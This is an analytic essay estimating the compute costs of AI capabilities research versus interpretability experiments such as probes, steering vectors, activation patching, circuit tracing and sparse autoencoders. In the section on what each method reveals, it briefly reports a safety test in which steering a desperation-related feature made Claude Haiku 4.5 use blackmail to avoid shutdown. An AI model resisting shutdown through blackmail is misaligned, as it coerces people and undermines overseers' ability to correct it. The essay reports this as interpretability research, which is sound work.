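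An earlier study at the University of Chicago reached a similar conclusion. Josephson (2025) describes it in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post in Epoch AI's newsletter. The team divided improvements into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which give little or no benefit until models are large. Three compute-independent improvements together gave a gain of 3.5 on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Gains reported in the literature for compute-dependent improvements range from 10 to 50 or more, and Josephson estimates that these improvements make up perhaps 99% of the cumulative total.

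The team trained at only one size, so its classification relies partly on which published models used each technique. One of its compute-dependent examples, multi-query attention, saves memory when a large model runs. Engineers can calculate that saving without training a large model, so the example is weak evidence that discovery needs large experiments. Nearly all the compute-dependent advances the team found were the Transformer or derived from it, and in Gundlach and colleagues' figures the Transformer alone accounts for 72% of the logarithmic gain. Both studies therefore depend heavily on one invention, which is too small a sample to predict how the next large improvement will behave.

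A scale-dependent improvement may also take little compute to discover. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) cataloged 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute behind each original paper. The models in the Transformer paper took about 4e19 FLOP in total, which is 29 H100-hours at the 40% utilization assumed here. FlashAttention, a faster way to relate tokens to one another, took 6.2e20 FLOP, or about 440 H100-hours. Researchers could have developed about half of the 36 innovations without exceeding the compute used to train GPT-2.

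These figures leave out failed experiments and much of the later work that confirmed each idea at scale, so they understate what researchers spent. They may still overstate what researchers needed to spend, because a team short of compute would run smaller tests and stop bad ones earlier. The largest Transformers in Gundlach and colleagues' own experiments, at 20 tokens per parameter, would need about four minutes each on an H100, yet runs of that size were enough to show the Transformer's advantage growing with scale. But Gundlach and colleagues had the benefit of hindsight, and they warn that some valuable changes may reduce performance in small models.

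Small runs misled researchers in one well-known case. In 2020 a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan used small models to estimate how to divide a larger compute budget between parameters and training text, and recommended too little text. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that the two should grow in equal proportion. Later researchers traced the error to the small model sizes, the way the OpenAI team counted parameters, and a fixed warmup, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises. More careful analysis could have corrected part of the error without larger runs.

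Researchers also disagree about how much progress depends on scale. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted statistical models to hundreds of published systems and concluded that changes in the scaling exponents had contributed very little. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues deserve more weight on this point because they could change one thing at a time, whereas published systems differ in many ways at once. But the experiments left out improvements in training data, which Epoch AI has suggested may account for most software progress. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. GPT-2 was already a Transformer and is small by current standards, so large gains have evidently been available at modest scale.

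### The dispute over near-frontier experiments

Skeptics of a software-driven explosion can accept all this and still argue that a laboratory can only tell which ideas to adopt by running experiments close in size to the largest training runs. At 1e24 FLOP, such an experiment takes about 710,000 H100-hours, or a month on roughly 1,000 chips. A laboratory with 100,000 chips for experiments could run about 1,200 of them a year, however many AI researchers it had. Whitfill and Wu counted experiments this way when they estimated that compute and labor are perfect complements.

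Davidson's evidence against this view is that near-frontier experiments became scarcer worldwide for ten years without slowing algorithmic progress. This evidence is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, it counts the whole world's compute, but Epoch AI notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have been expanding their compute faster than the world as a whole. Near-frontier experiments may not have become much scarcer at the companies that do the most important research. Second, steady measured progress need not mean a steady flow of discoveries. If the Transformer's advantage over older designs grows with compute, larger training budgets raise measured efficiency even when nobody invents anything. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger models that all use one added technique, mixture of experts, in which only part of the model processes each token. The models'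 efficiency improves by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but does not improve when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

Josephson argues that leading laboratories can learn enough from mid-scale experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s that they do not need constant frontier runs, but that experiments of this size would have been considered enormous a few years ago.

The growth rate of experiment compute is a rough test of how close to the frontier experiments must be. The compute behind new innovations should grow as fast as the largest training runs if only near-frontier experiments count, but it need not grow at all if small runs are always enough. Barnett found that this compute grew 2.5 times a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4) among innovations that used a significant amount of it. The training compute of notable models grew about 4.1 times a year, according to an estimate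 that Gundlach and colleagues cite. Experiments therefore became larger but shrank relative to the frontier, which fits Josephson's account best. Some of the growth may reflect the compute researchers had available rather than the amount they needed, and Barnett's catalog covers only published work.

Ho and Whitfill propose settling the matter by experiment. They suggest randomizing researchers' compute budgets, running scaling experiments to test whether algorithms that succeed in small training runs also succeed in large ones, and separating the effect of better data from that of better algorithms. They acknowledge that a test at frontier scale needs a frontier-sized training run, which only a few companies can afford. A laboratory could start by checking its existing records to see how often the changes that looked best in small runs also looked best in large ones.

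### How laboratories divide their spending

Estimating the compute share requires company budgets as well as the price of an experiment, because the share also depends on how many experiments a laboratory runs. Ho and Whitfill's figure of 59% for OpenAI is from 2024, and spending on compute has risen steeply since.

In its filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic reported $8.945 billion in compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion in the same period of 2025 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $0.7 billion imply operating costs of about $17 billion, of which compute and infrastructure made up 53%. That percentage doesn't measure compute's share of research spending, because the compute figure includes serving customers and the remaining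 costs include far more than researchers' pay. Epoch AI divides Anthropic's compute between research and other uses, but it cannot separate the company's staff costs.

A rough calculation can still narrow the range. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill for July through September 2026 was almost $10 billion by You's estimate. If only a quarter of that, $2.5 billion, went to research, the same amount would pay about 8,300 people for the quarter at $100,000 per person per month, so the compute share would be above 50% unless Anthropic had more researchers than that. With 3,000 researchers, a number chosen only for illustration, the share would be 74%, or 85% if half the bill went to research.

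These percentages are too high for experiment compute alone, since research compute can also include final training runs and running AI researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, uses a lower value. In the model that Tadepalli adopts, software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, so the compute share is 0.45. With compute fixed, ten times the labor then makes research 3.5 times as fast, compared with 1.8 times for a compute share of 0.74. For capabilities research as a whole, a compute share of 0.45 to 0.75 is reasonable until companies publish better figures.

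The share also depends on how much compute a company can get. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and that having less compute makes it harder to run experiments. A shortage can also push a company to use compute more efficiently. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for its largest Llama 3.1 model. But Josephson points out that the innovations that helped DeepSeek most work best at scale.

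### Capabilities work that needs little training

A laboratory short of experiment compute can also move researchers to capabilities work that needs little or no training. One example is scaffolding, the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools, instructions, memory and a procedure for checking its work. To test a new scaffold, researchers run a finished model on a set of tasks. Suppose the model uses 100 billion parameters per token and generates 200,000 tokens on each of 500 tasks, or 100 million tokens in total. That takes 2 × 100 billion × 100 million, or 2e19 FLOP, which is about 14 H100-hours at 40% utilization. Generating text often uses chips less efficiently, and at 10% utilization the test would take 57 H100-hours. Either way, it costs about as much as the sweep in the pretraining project and needs no confirming run on a larger model.

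Nine of the 36 innovations in Barnett's catalog needed a negligible number of FLOP because they perform the same mathematics with faster code. Because the results are identical, engineers can check them with a few forward and backward passes instead of a full training run. The tests may still need many chips at once. ZeRO, a method for dividing a model's training data structures among chips, used hardware with a combined speed of 50,000 trillion FLOP per second, equivalent to about 50 H100s, although the tests themselves took little compute. A ten-minute test on 1,000 H100s would take about 170 H100-hours. Shortcuts that alter the arithmetic, such as storing numbers with fewer digits, take more compute to test because small errors can accumulate during training.

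Post-training, which turns a pretrained model into a useful assistant or teaches it to reason, falls between these cases. Barnett notes that it has generally used much less compute than pretraining, but this may change as companies spend more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though the models cost more to run.

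These options weaken the contrast between capabilities research that trains models and interpretability research that only runs finished ones. Davidson thinks scaffolding is one way research might get around a compute bottleneck. AI researchers with little experiment compute could work on scaffolds and faster code while a few colleagues used the large training runs. But if a training program already uses 40% of a chip's peak speed, better code for the same calculations can make it at most 2.5 times as fast, and a scaffold can improve a model only as far as the model can use the help.

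## How to price an interpretability experiment on a fixed model

When an interpretability experiment leaves the model's parameters unchanged, its price depends mainly on how many tokens the model must process.

This section's example is a model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers. Each layer outputs 8,192 numbers per token. A forward pass takes 1.4e11 FLOP per token, so collecting activations on 10 million tokens, or 100,000 passages of 100 tokens each, takes 1.4e18 FLOP, about one H100-hour at 40% utilization.

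### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to predict some property of the text, such as whether a request is dangerous. The researcher labels a set of texts, runs the model on them and saves one layer's activations. They then fit a weight for each of the layer's 8,192 activations, so that the weighted sum is high for texts with the property and low for the others. High accuracy on new texts shows that the activations contain information about the property.

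Almost all of the compute goes to collecting the activations. Training a probe for each of the 80 layers takes 6 × 8,192 × 80 × 10 million, or 3.9e13 FLOP, for one pass through the 10 million tokens. Even 100 passes would add less than 0.3% to the compute used for collection.

The probe accounts for only part of a real project's cost. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports using two H100s to compute activations and up to two hours on one A100, the H100's slower predecessor, to train probes. The whole project cost about $7,000, including data generation and failed experiments. The most expensive debugging was for language models fine-tuned as a comparison. Google has since added probes to production versions of Gemini, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

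### Steering vectors

Steering changes a model's activations to see whether its behavior changes. The researcher writes pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as formality, and subtracts the average activations for the casual prompts from those for the formal ones. Adding a multiple of the resulting steering vector to a layer's output while the model writes should make the text more formal.

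For 1,000 pairs of 100-token prompts, finding the vector takes 2.8e16 FLOP, or just over a minute on one H100. The method in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) took about 15 minutes for 1,000 pairs and needed no backward pass.

Testing the vector takes longer than extracting it because the researcher doesn't know in advance which layer and strength will work. Trying ten strengths at each of ten layers on 500 prompts, with 200 output tokens each, means generating 10 million tokens. That takes one H100-hour at 40% utilization, or four at 10%, which is more realistic for generating text. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), extracting 1,536 vectors took 3 to 4 H100-hours per model, while testing them in about 98,000 configurations took 10 to 18.

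Researchers can sometimes avoid generating text altogether. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could detect steering. They added a concept's vector while the model processed the first turn of a conversation, removed it, and then asked the model whether a concept had been injected. Instead of sampling many answers, they read the probability of "yes" directly from the model's output. They report that this takes several orders of magnitude less compute for measuring small shifts in that probability.

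### Activation patching

Activation patching identifies which parts of a model cause a particular behavior. A standard test uses the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The researcher also writes a version with the names swapped, then follows these steps:

1. Run the swapped version and save its activations.
2. Run the original, but replace one activation, such as the output of layer 30 at the tenth token, with the saved one.
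3. Let the later layers recompute, and measure how much the model's preference for "Mary" changes.
4. Repeat for every other layer and token position.

On the 70-billion-parameter model, patching 80 layers at 100 positions on 1,000 prompts takes 8 million forward passes of 100 tokens each. That is 1.1e20 FLOP, or about 80 H100-hours, nearly as much compute as training a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens. A patch affects only later layers, and only the tokens from its position onward, so efficient code can reuse the rest of the computation and reduce the total to about 20 H100-hours.

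Patching smaller components takes more compute because there are more of them. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) patched all 14,336 neurons in one layer of Gemma-2-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google. This took an average of 53 to 125 seconds per prompt, depending on the task. At that speed, patching all 42 layers on 1,000 prompts would take roughly 620 to 1,460 GPU-hours, for a model about an eighth the size of the one in the example.

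### What the gradient approximation saves and loses

Attribution patching estimates the effect of each patch without running it. Let M(a) be the score the researcher is measuring, such as the model's preference for "Mary", as a function of an activation a. If patching changes the activation by δ, then

M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ ∇M(a) · δ

The gradient, ∇M(a), is the rate at which the score changes with each number in the activation. A single backward pass computes the gradients for every component, so attribution patching needs only two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, as *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) explains.

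The backward pass takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token instead of the usual 4, because the experiment doesn't update the parameters. The total is 6 FLOP per parameter per token, or 4.2e16 FLOP for 1,000 pairs of 100-token prompts. That takes just under two minutes on one H100, compared with 80 hours for exact patching.

The approximation assumes that the score changes linearly with the activation, but later layers often respond nonlinearly. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured the resulting error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. On Llama-3.1-8B, the error was 20% for the Mary-and-John task and 53% for recalling facts. On Gemma-2-9B, it was 61% for recalling facts.

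Errors this large can hide an important component. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, and one head in GPT-2 detects repeated words. It had the seventh-largest effect on the Mary-and-John task when measured by exact patching, but attribution patching underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. A common compromise is to screen every component with attribution patching, then patch only the most promising ones exactly. Exact patching of 100 candidates on 1,000 prompts takes about one H100-hour. The exact step removes false positives, but a researcher who checked only the top 20 candidates would still have missed that head.

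Zhang and Wang reduce the error by adding a second-order term, ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. The term accounts for how the gradient changes along the patch, and computing it takes one more backward pass per component. On models of 8 billion parameters or more, the correction took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours, while an established alternative would have needed about 25 GPU-days per task. Applying the correction in five small steps cut the error on Llama-3.1-8B from 20% to 3.5% for the Mary-and-John task, but only from 53% to 49% for factual recall, so it can't replace exact patching on every task.

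Zhang and colleagues found much smaller errors for neurons in Gemma-2-9B. The total error was 1.4% to 1.8% of the total effect, and the estimate took about 0.3 seconds per layer. The two results are compatible because changing one neuron usually disturbs the model less than changing a whole attention head, and because the neuron measure covers all the neurons in a layer instead of the five most important components. The approximation is therefore better for surveying many small components than for ranking a few large ones.

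### Tracing a circuit with existing transcoders

Individual neurons are hard to interpret because each often responds to several unrelated concepts. A transcoder imitates one part of the model using features that are easier to interpret. Once someone has trained transcoders for every layer, other researchers can use them to trace a circuit, the chain of features that leads from a prompt to an answer.

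*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a free software library for doing this. The library runs the prompt and records which features are active. It then holds some of the model's nonlinear steps fixed, including the attention pattern, which determines how much each token draws on the others. With those steps fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, and one backward pass from a feature gives all its contributions exactly. Repeating this for thousands of features produces a graph, which the library prunes to the most important connections.

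In one example, Gemma-2-2B completes "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in" with "Austin". The graph contains features for Texas between Dallas and Austin, which suggests that the model first identifies the state. To check this, Hanna and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and strengthened features for California, and the model's most likely answer became "Sacramento".

On the 70-billion-parameter model, tracing 7,500 features for a 100-token prompt would take at most 1.1e17 FLOP, or about four minutes on one H100. Actual programs are less efficient. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports 20 minutes on one H100 for a simple question about an image, with the same limit of 7,500 features. At that speed, 1,000 prompts would take 333 H100-hours.

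Checking a circuit can take longer than finding it. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (2026) gives timings for another tracing method on a 13-billion-parameter model. Extracting the important connections for 100 short texts took three hours, and testing whether those connections reproduced the model's predictions took 32 hours.

These prices assume that transcoders already exist, which is less likely for larger models. Hanna and colleagues' library supports models of up to 14 billion parameters. Google DeepMind offers transcoders for models of up to 27 billion, but *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* warns that circuit analysis can become very expensive on the larger ones. For a 70-billion-parameter model without published transcoders, someone would have to train them first. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoid this training by tracing neurons directly and grouping those with similar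 roles. They applied the method to models of 8 billion and 32 billion parameters.

### What published projects used

Reported totals for whole projects range from tens to hundreds of GPU-hours. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), which studies how instructions placed before a conversation change a model's internal computation, used about 79 GPU-hours. About 50 of those went to three models with 32, 70 and 72 billion parameters. The two largest took 12 to 20 hours each, mostly to generate text. For the 14 smaller models, generating text took about 12 hours and activation patching took less than three.

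*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), a patching and probing study of attention heads, used 60 to 80 A100-hours, and its experiments on large models needed only forward passes. *Steerable but Not Decodable* used about 200 H100-hours and 50 H200-hours, including preliminary experiments. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), a study of spatial reasoning that also trained sparse autoencoders, had the largest total, about 500 A100-hours.

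By comparison, the hypothetical pretraining project took about 9,100 H100-hours to test one idea. At $3 per H100-hour, the compute for a 200-hour interpretability project costs $600. If one person works on it for a month at Anthropic's staff costs, compute is about 0.6% of the total, versus 21% for the pretraining project. Compute's share of interpretability costs might be higher if researchers had more chips, since they could patch more components, use more prompts or study larger models.

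### Costs that FLOP counts leave out

The most obvious of these costs is holding the model in memory. At two bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 GB, but an H100 holds only 80 GB, so even a one-minute experiment needs at least two chips. A trillion-parameter model would need 25 H100s for its parameters alone. Even if it uses only a fraction of its parameters on each token, all of them must stay in memory because the next token may need different ones. If a researcher keeps the trillion-parameter model loaded for an eight-hour day, the experiments occupy 200 H100-hours, even if the calculations take only one H100-hour.

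Sharing a loaded model reduces that waste. Neuronpedia is a website that lets people trace circuits in small models without their own chips. It had produced more than 7,000 graphs by the time Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and other researchers reviewed the method there. But sharing can slow research down when people have to wait their turn. Someone who waits an hour for each five-minute experiment can run only seven in an eight-hour day, however little compute each one takes.

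Storage can also cost more than the calculation. Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026) calculate in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* that saving one activation vector per layer for 1,500 tokens takes about 2 GB in a model with the dimensions used here. At that rate, the 10 million tokens in the example would produce about 13 TB of data from one H100-hour of compute. Researchers can reduce this by saving activations only from the layers and positions they need, but they have to choose these in advance or run the model again.

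Ordinary software for running large models discards activations, and adding code to capture them can make it very slow. On an 8-billion-parameter model, Desai and colleagues sped up one analysis from 0.6 to about 25 tokens per second by avoiding repeated forward passes. Their system reached 21 tokens per second on a 70-billion-parameter model with four GPUs. Generating 10 million tokens at that speed would take 132 hours. The figure of one H100-hour applies only when the model reads existing text in large batches. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026), saving activations while models generated their reasoning took several weeks to months in total and produced about 3 terabytes of data.

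All of these experiments take more compute when run on agent transcripts. The transcript of an AI agent working on a long task can contain 100,000 tokens of text, commands and results, making it 1,000 times as long as the prompts in the patching example. By the 2 FLOP rule, running the 70-billion-parameter model once over 1,000 such transcripts takes about 10 H100-hours, and patching 8,000 places in each would take 80,000 H100-hours. The true figures are about twice as high because the rule omits attention between tokens, which at this length takes as much compute as everything else.

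Circuit tracing is even harder to extend to long texts because the number of active features grows with the length of the prompt, and the number of possible connections between them grows with the square of that length. *CodeCircuit* (2026) describes tracing circuits in a 2-billion-parameter model with at most 8,192 features per graph. Prompts of more than 550 characters were too long to include.

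### Why the size of the model still matters

A model ten times as large needs ten times as much compute for each forward pass, so probing, steering and attribution patching on the same texts also need ten times as much. The compute for exact patching of every component grows by more than that because larger models have more components. Pretraining compute grows a hundredfold because the amount of training text also grows tenfold. The compute advantage of working with a fixed model therefore grows with model size, provided that the experiment uses the same amount of text.

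Interpretability researchers have less freedom to choose a small model, though, because they can only study a behavior in a model that has it. Lindsey and colleagues note in their review that circuits found in small models have often been less "exciting" than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic.

Some findings carry over between models. For example, the intermediate step from Dallas to Texas appears in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-2B. Other effects depend on model size. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested steering on 23 concepts in the Pythia family of models. Steering worked for five concepts at 160 million parameters and nine at 6.9 billion, with little change above 2.8 billion.

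Even models of about the same size can behave differently. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that a document explaining how introspection might work helped a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model detect steering. With the document, that model reached 70% accuracy and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 89%. But the same document reduced Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%. Results are therefore more likely to carry over when the small model shows the same behavior and belongs to the same family, but neither condition guarantees it.

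An interpretability researcher can develop a method on a small model and then, if a large model is available, usually repeat the decisive test on it with a few GPU-hours. In the pretraining project, by contrast, large confirming runs took most of the compute. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) describes a way to also reuse the small model's vectors, by learning a linear map from its activations to those of a larger related model. Learning the map still requires activations from both models.

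### What each price buys

The table gives prices for the 70-billion-parameter model, assuming 100-token prompts where the model reads existing text. They exclude memory, storage and waiting time.

| Method | Experiment | H100-hours | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 80 layers, 100 positions, 1,000 prompts | 0.03 | Which parts of the model probably matter here? |
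| Linear probes | One per layer, 10 million tokens | 1 | Do the activations contain this information? |
| Steering | 10 layers, 10 strengths, 500 prompts | 1 to 4 | Does changing this direction change the behavior? |
| Activation patching | 80 layers, 100 positions, 1,000 prompts | 20 to 80 | Which activations cause the difference between two prompts? |
| Circuit tracing | 1,000 prompts, existing transcoders | 75 or more | Through which steps did the model reach this answer? |

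A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the decoded information. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, one probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer tested, yet steering at the early layers had no effect.

Steering can show that similar features have different effects. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features in one of its models that both respond to the color green. Suppressing one changed the model's answer about the color of grass from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other didn't change the answer. The second feature mattered when the question was about green's numerical color code. Anthropic also used steering on a safety test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The model normally refused, but strengthening one feature related to desperation made it blackmail. Strengthening several similar features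 had no effect.

A steering vector that works in one setting may fail in another. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors for traits such as writing style. Their effects weakened significantly when the task changed to summarizing text or writing emails.

Circuit tracing gives the most detailed account of how a model produces a single answer, but it reveals little about how the model behaves in general. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 without showing how it adds numbers in general. To find the general method, researchers have to compare many related prompts, which multiplies the compute required. The graphs also leave out how the model decides which tokens to attend to. In some graphs, the transcoders fail to reproduce so much of the model's activity that the important steps are missing.

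## How the price changes when sparse autoencoders are trained

Tracing a circuit takes a few minutes per prompt because someone else has already trained the transcoders. Studies that look up features in a published sparse autoencoder (SAE) also skip the training. Training transcoders or SAEs doesn't change the language model, but it requires activations from up to billions of tokens, and some of these networks have far more parameters than the language model itself.

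### Training an SAE

Researchers usually train an SAE on the activations from one site in a model, such as the output of layer 20. Suppose that each token's activations at that site form a list of d numbers, and that the dictionary will have m features. Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the language model on some text and save the d numbers for each token.
2. Multiply each list by an m × d matrix, the encoder, to get a score for every feature. Set most of the scores to zero, leaving perhaps a hundred features active.
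3. Multiply the remaining scores by a d × m matrix, the decoder, to reconstruct the original list.
4. Adjust both matrices to reduce the error in the reconstruction.

The limit on active features is there to make them interpretable, because the SAE can use only a few to describe each token. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, enforce the limit directly by keeping a fixed number of the highest scores. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, give each feature a threshold and minimize

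loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

Here x is the original list, x̂ is the reconstruction, and λ sets the penalty for each active feature. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Nobody knows the best balance in advance, so researchers often train several SAEs at the same site, each with a different limit on active features.

The encoder and decoder each contain d × m parameters. By the 6 FLOP rule, training both on T tokens takes about

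12 × d × m × T

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with m features on T tokens of d-dimensional activations takes about 12 × d × m × T FLOP if the computer carries out every multiplication, including those for inactive features. Producing the activations takes another 2 × N × T FLOP for a language model with N parameters. The two amounts of compute are equal when m = N/(6d), which is about 1.4 million features for the 70-billion-parameter model in the previous section, where d is 8,192. Training a larger SAE takes more compute than the forward passes that supply its activations.

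A single-layer transcoder, which imitates part of a layer instead of reproducing its activations, has the same two matrices and therefore the same price.

The formula can be checked against an SAE from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection for its Gemma 2 models. The SAE has 131,072 features and was trained on activations from 8 billion tokens in Gemma 2 9B, where d is 3,584. The formula gives 4.5e19 FLOP, or 32 H100-hours at 40% utilization, which costs about $95 at $3 per hour. Lieberum and colleagues report that an SAE of this size processed a batch of 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, at 50.8% of the chips' peak speed. The formula implies 52%, so it is accurate to within a few percent. Running Gemma 2 9B on the same 8 billion tokens takes about 1.4e20 FLOP, three times as much as training the SAE, but a single run can supply activations for every site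 in the model.

### SAEs that cost a dollar

Much smaller SAEs are enough to test many ideas. In a comment under *SAEBench* (Can, Karvonen and colleagues, 2024), the post announcing a benchmark for SAEs, Adam Karvonen wrote that a training run often costs about $1, including generating the activations. Karvonen's example was six SAEs with different limits on active features, each with about 16,000 features, trained on Gemma 2 2B's activations for 200 million tokens. The formula gives 5.4e17 FLOP for the six SAEs and 1.0e18 for running the language model, or 1.1 H100-hours in total. That would cost about $3 at the price assumed here, and less if the researcher ran the model only up to the layer whose activations the SAEs use.

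Karvonen suggested that SAE improvements could be a good early target for automated AI research. An agent could propose a change to the loss function, train an SAE and get a numerical score, all for about a dollar. By comparison, the hypothetical pretraining project used $27,000 of compute to test one idea.

The weak point in this plan is the score, because nobody knows the true features of a language model. Benchmarks therefore measure SAE quality indirectly, for example by testing whether a few features are enough to identify the language of a text. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested the metrics in SAEBench on four variants of one SAE design, each trained from three random starting points. The variants differed by clearly more than chance on only 7 of 34 metrics, and 4 of those 7 measured only how well the SAE reconstructs activations. On several other metrics,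 the best variant was different for each of the three starting points. Scores on two families of metrics could even fall as the SAEs trained. An agent that ran each idea once and kept the one with the highest score would often be choosing by chance.

*SAEBench*, the later paper on the benchmark by Karvonen and Rager, found that gains on the usual indirect measures do not reliably lead to better practical performance. Automated researchers therefore benefit from low training costs only to the extent that they can reliably compare the results. This comparison is easier for pretraining researchers because the loss directly measures how well the model predicts text.

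Better evaluation also takes more compute. Chanin ran the benchmark on 232 snapshots of 16 SAEs, which were trained on 9.6 billion tokens in total. Running Gemma 2 2B on that many tokens takes at most 35 H100-hours. For one of the metrics, a language model writes a description of each of 1,000 features, and a second model uses the descriptions to predict when the features will be active. If this takes 5,000 tokens per feature on models with 100 billion parameters, it uses 0.7 H100-hours per snapshot, or about 160 for all 232. These assumptions are rough, but they suggest that evaluating small SAEs can easily take more compute than training them. Chanin reduced the number of datasets and features in one of the checks to save compute.

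### Covering every layer of a model

An SAE at one site can't show how information changes from layer to layer. For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at three sites in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and at a few layers of the 27B model. The main release has more than 400 SAEs, and there are over 2,000 counting versions with different limits on active features.

The project took more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so 20% is about 6.3e22 FLOP, or 44,000 H100-hours. That is roughly 15% of the compute needed to train Gemma 2 9B on its 8 trillion tokens, and almost five times as much as the hypothetical pretraining project. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers and therefore 126 sites. According to the formula, training five SAEs of 131,072 features at each site would take 2.8e22 FLOP, nearly half the total.

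To train those 630 SAEs, Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 pebibytes (22 million gigabytes) of activations and let many training jobs read the same data. If each SAE had generated its own activations, the forward passes would have taken about 4.5e22 FLOP and increased the project's total compute by about 70%, even if every run had stopped at the layer of interest.

They calculate that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once, though they note that exact figures depend on the infrastructure. The advantage may be smaller for a team that rents storage. The activations for one site of Gemma 2 9B take up about 110 terabytes, which would cost $2,200 a month to store at an assumed $20 per terabyte. Regenerating them takes at most 100 H100-hours, or $300. At those prices, storage saves money only if it replaces at least eight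 reruns a month.

Compression makes storing activations more attractive. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit et al., 2026) describes a free software library that stores each activation with fewer digits and then compresses the file. For a run on 300 million tokens from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, this reduced the data from about 20 terabytes to about 4, but the rounding introduced an error of 12.5% in the stored activations.

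Google DeepMind released a second collection, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), in December 2025. It contains SAEs and transcoders trained on every layer of all five Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to Google DeepMind, the project required storing about 110 petabytes of data, five times as much as the first collection. *Gemma Scope 2* also includes much more expensive networks that span several layers.

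### Transcoders that span many layers

A model may spread one feature over several layers. Separate transcoders then learn several copies of it, which clutters the circuit graph. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the activations at one layer and helps predict the output of that layer and every later one, so the copies can merge into a single feature.

This requires many more decoders. With L layers, the average feature writes to about L/2 of them and needs a separate decoder for each, so the training compute is about

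6 × d × m × T × (1 + L/2)

where m is now the total number of features across all layers. If the number of features per layer stays the same, m also grows with L, so the cost grows with the square of the number of layers. A model with 80 layers would need more than nine times as much compute as one with 26, even if its activations were no wider.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) estimates the compute needed to train cross-layer transcoders on two of the Gemma 2 models. A transcoder with 2 million features, trained on 1 billion tokens from the 2-billion-parameter model, takes 3.8e20 FLOP. One with 5 million features, trained on 3 billion tokens from the 9-billion-parameter model, takes 6.9e21. The formula gives 3.9e20 and 7.1e21. The paper's estimates equal about 270 and 4,800 H100-hours at 40% utilization, or 210 and 3,844 at the 50% the paper assumes. The first transcoder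 has about 64 billion parameters, roughly 25 times as many as the language model itself.

Training can take much longer than the formula implies. Draye and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, with about 1 million features and 300 million tokens. The formula gives 3.5e19 FLOP, or 24 H100-hours. The run took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 H100-hours, more than five times the estimate. Moving data and dividing the network among chips may account for much of the difference. Ameisen and colleagues warn that a cross-layer transcoder sends many times more data between chips than single-layer transcoders do for the same amount of calculation.

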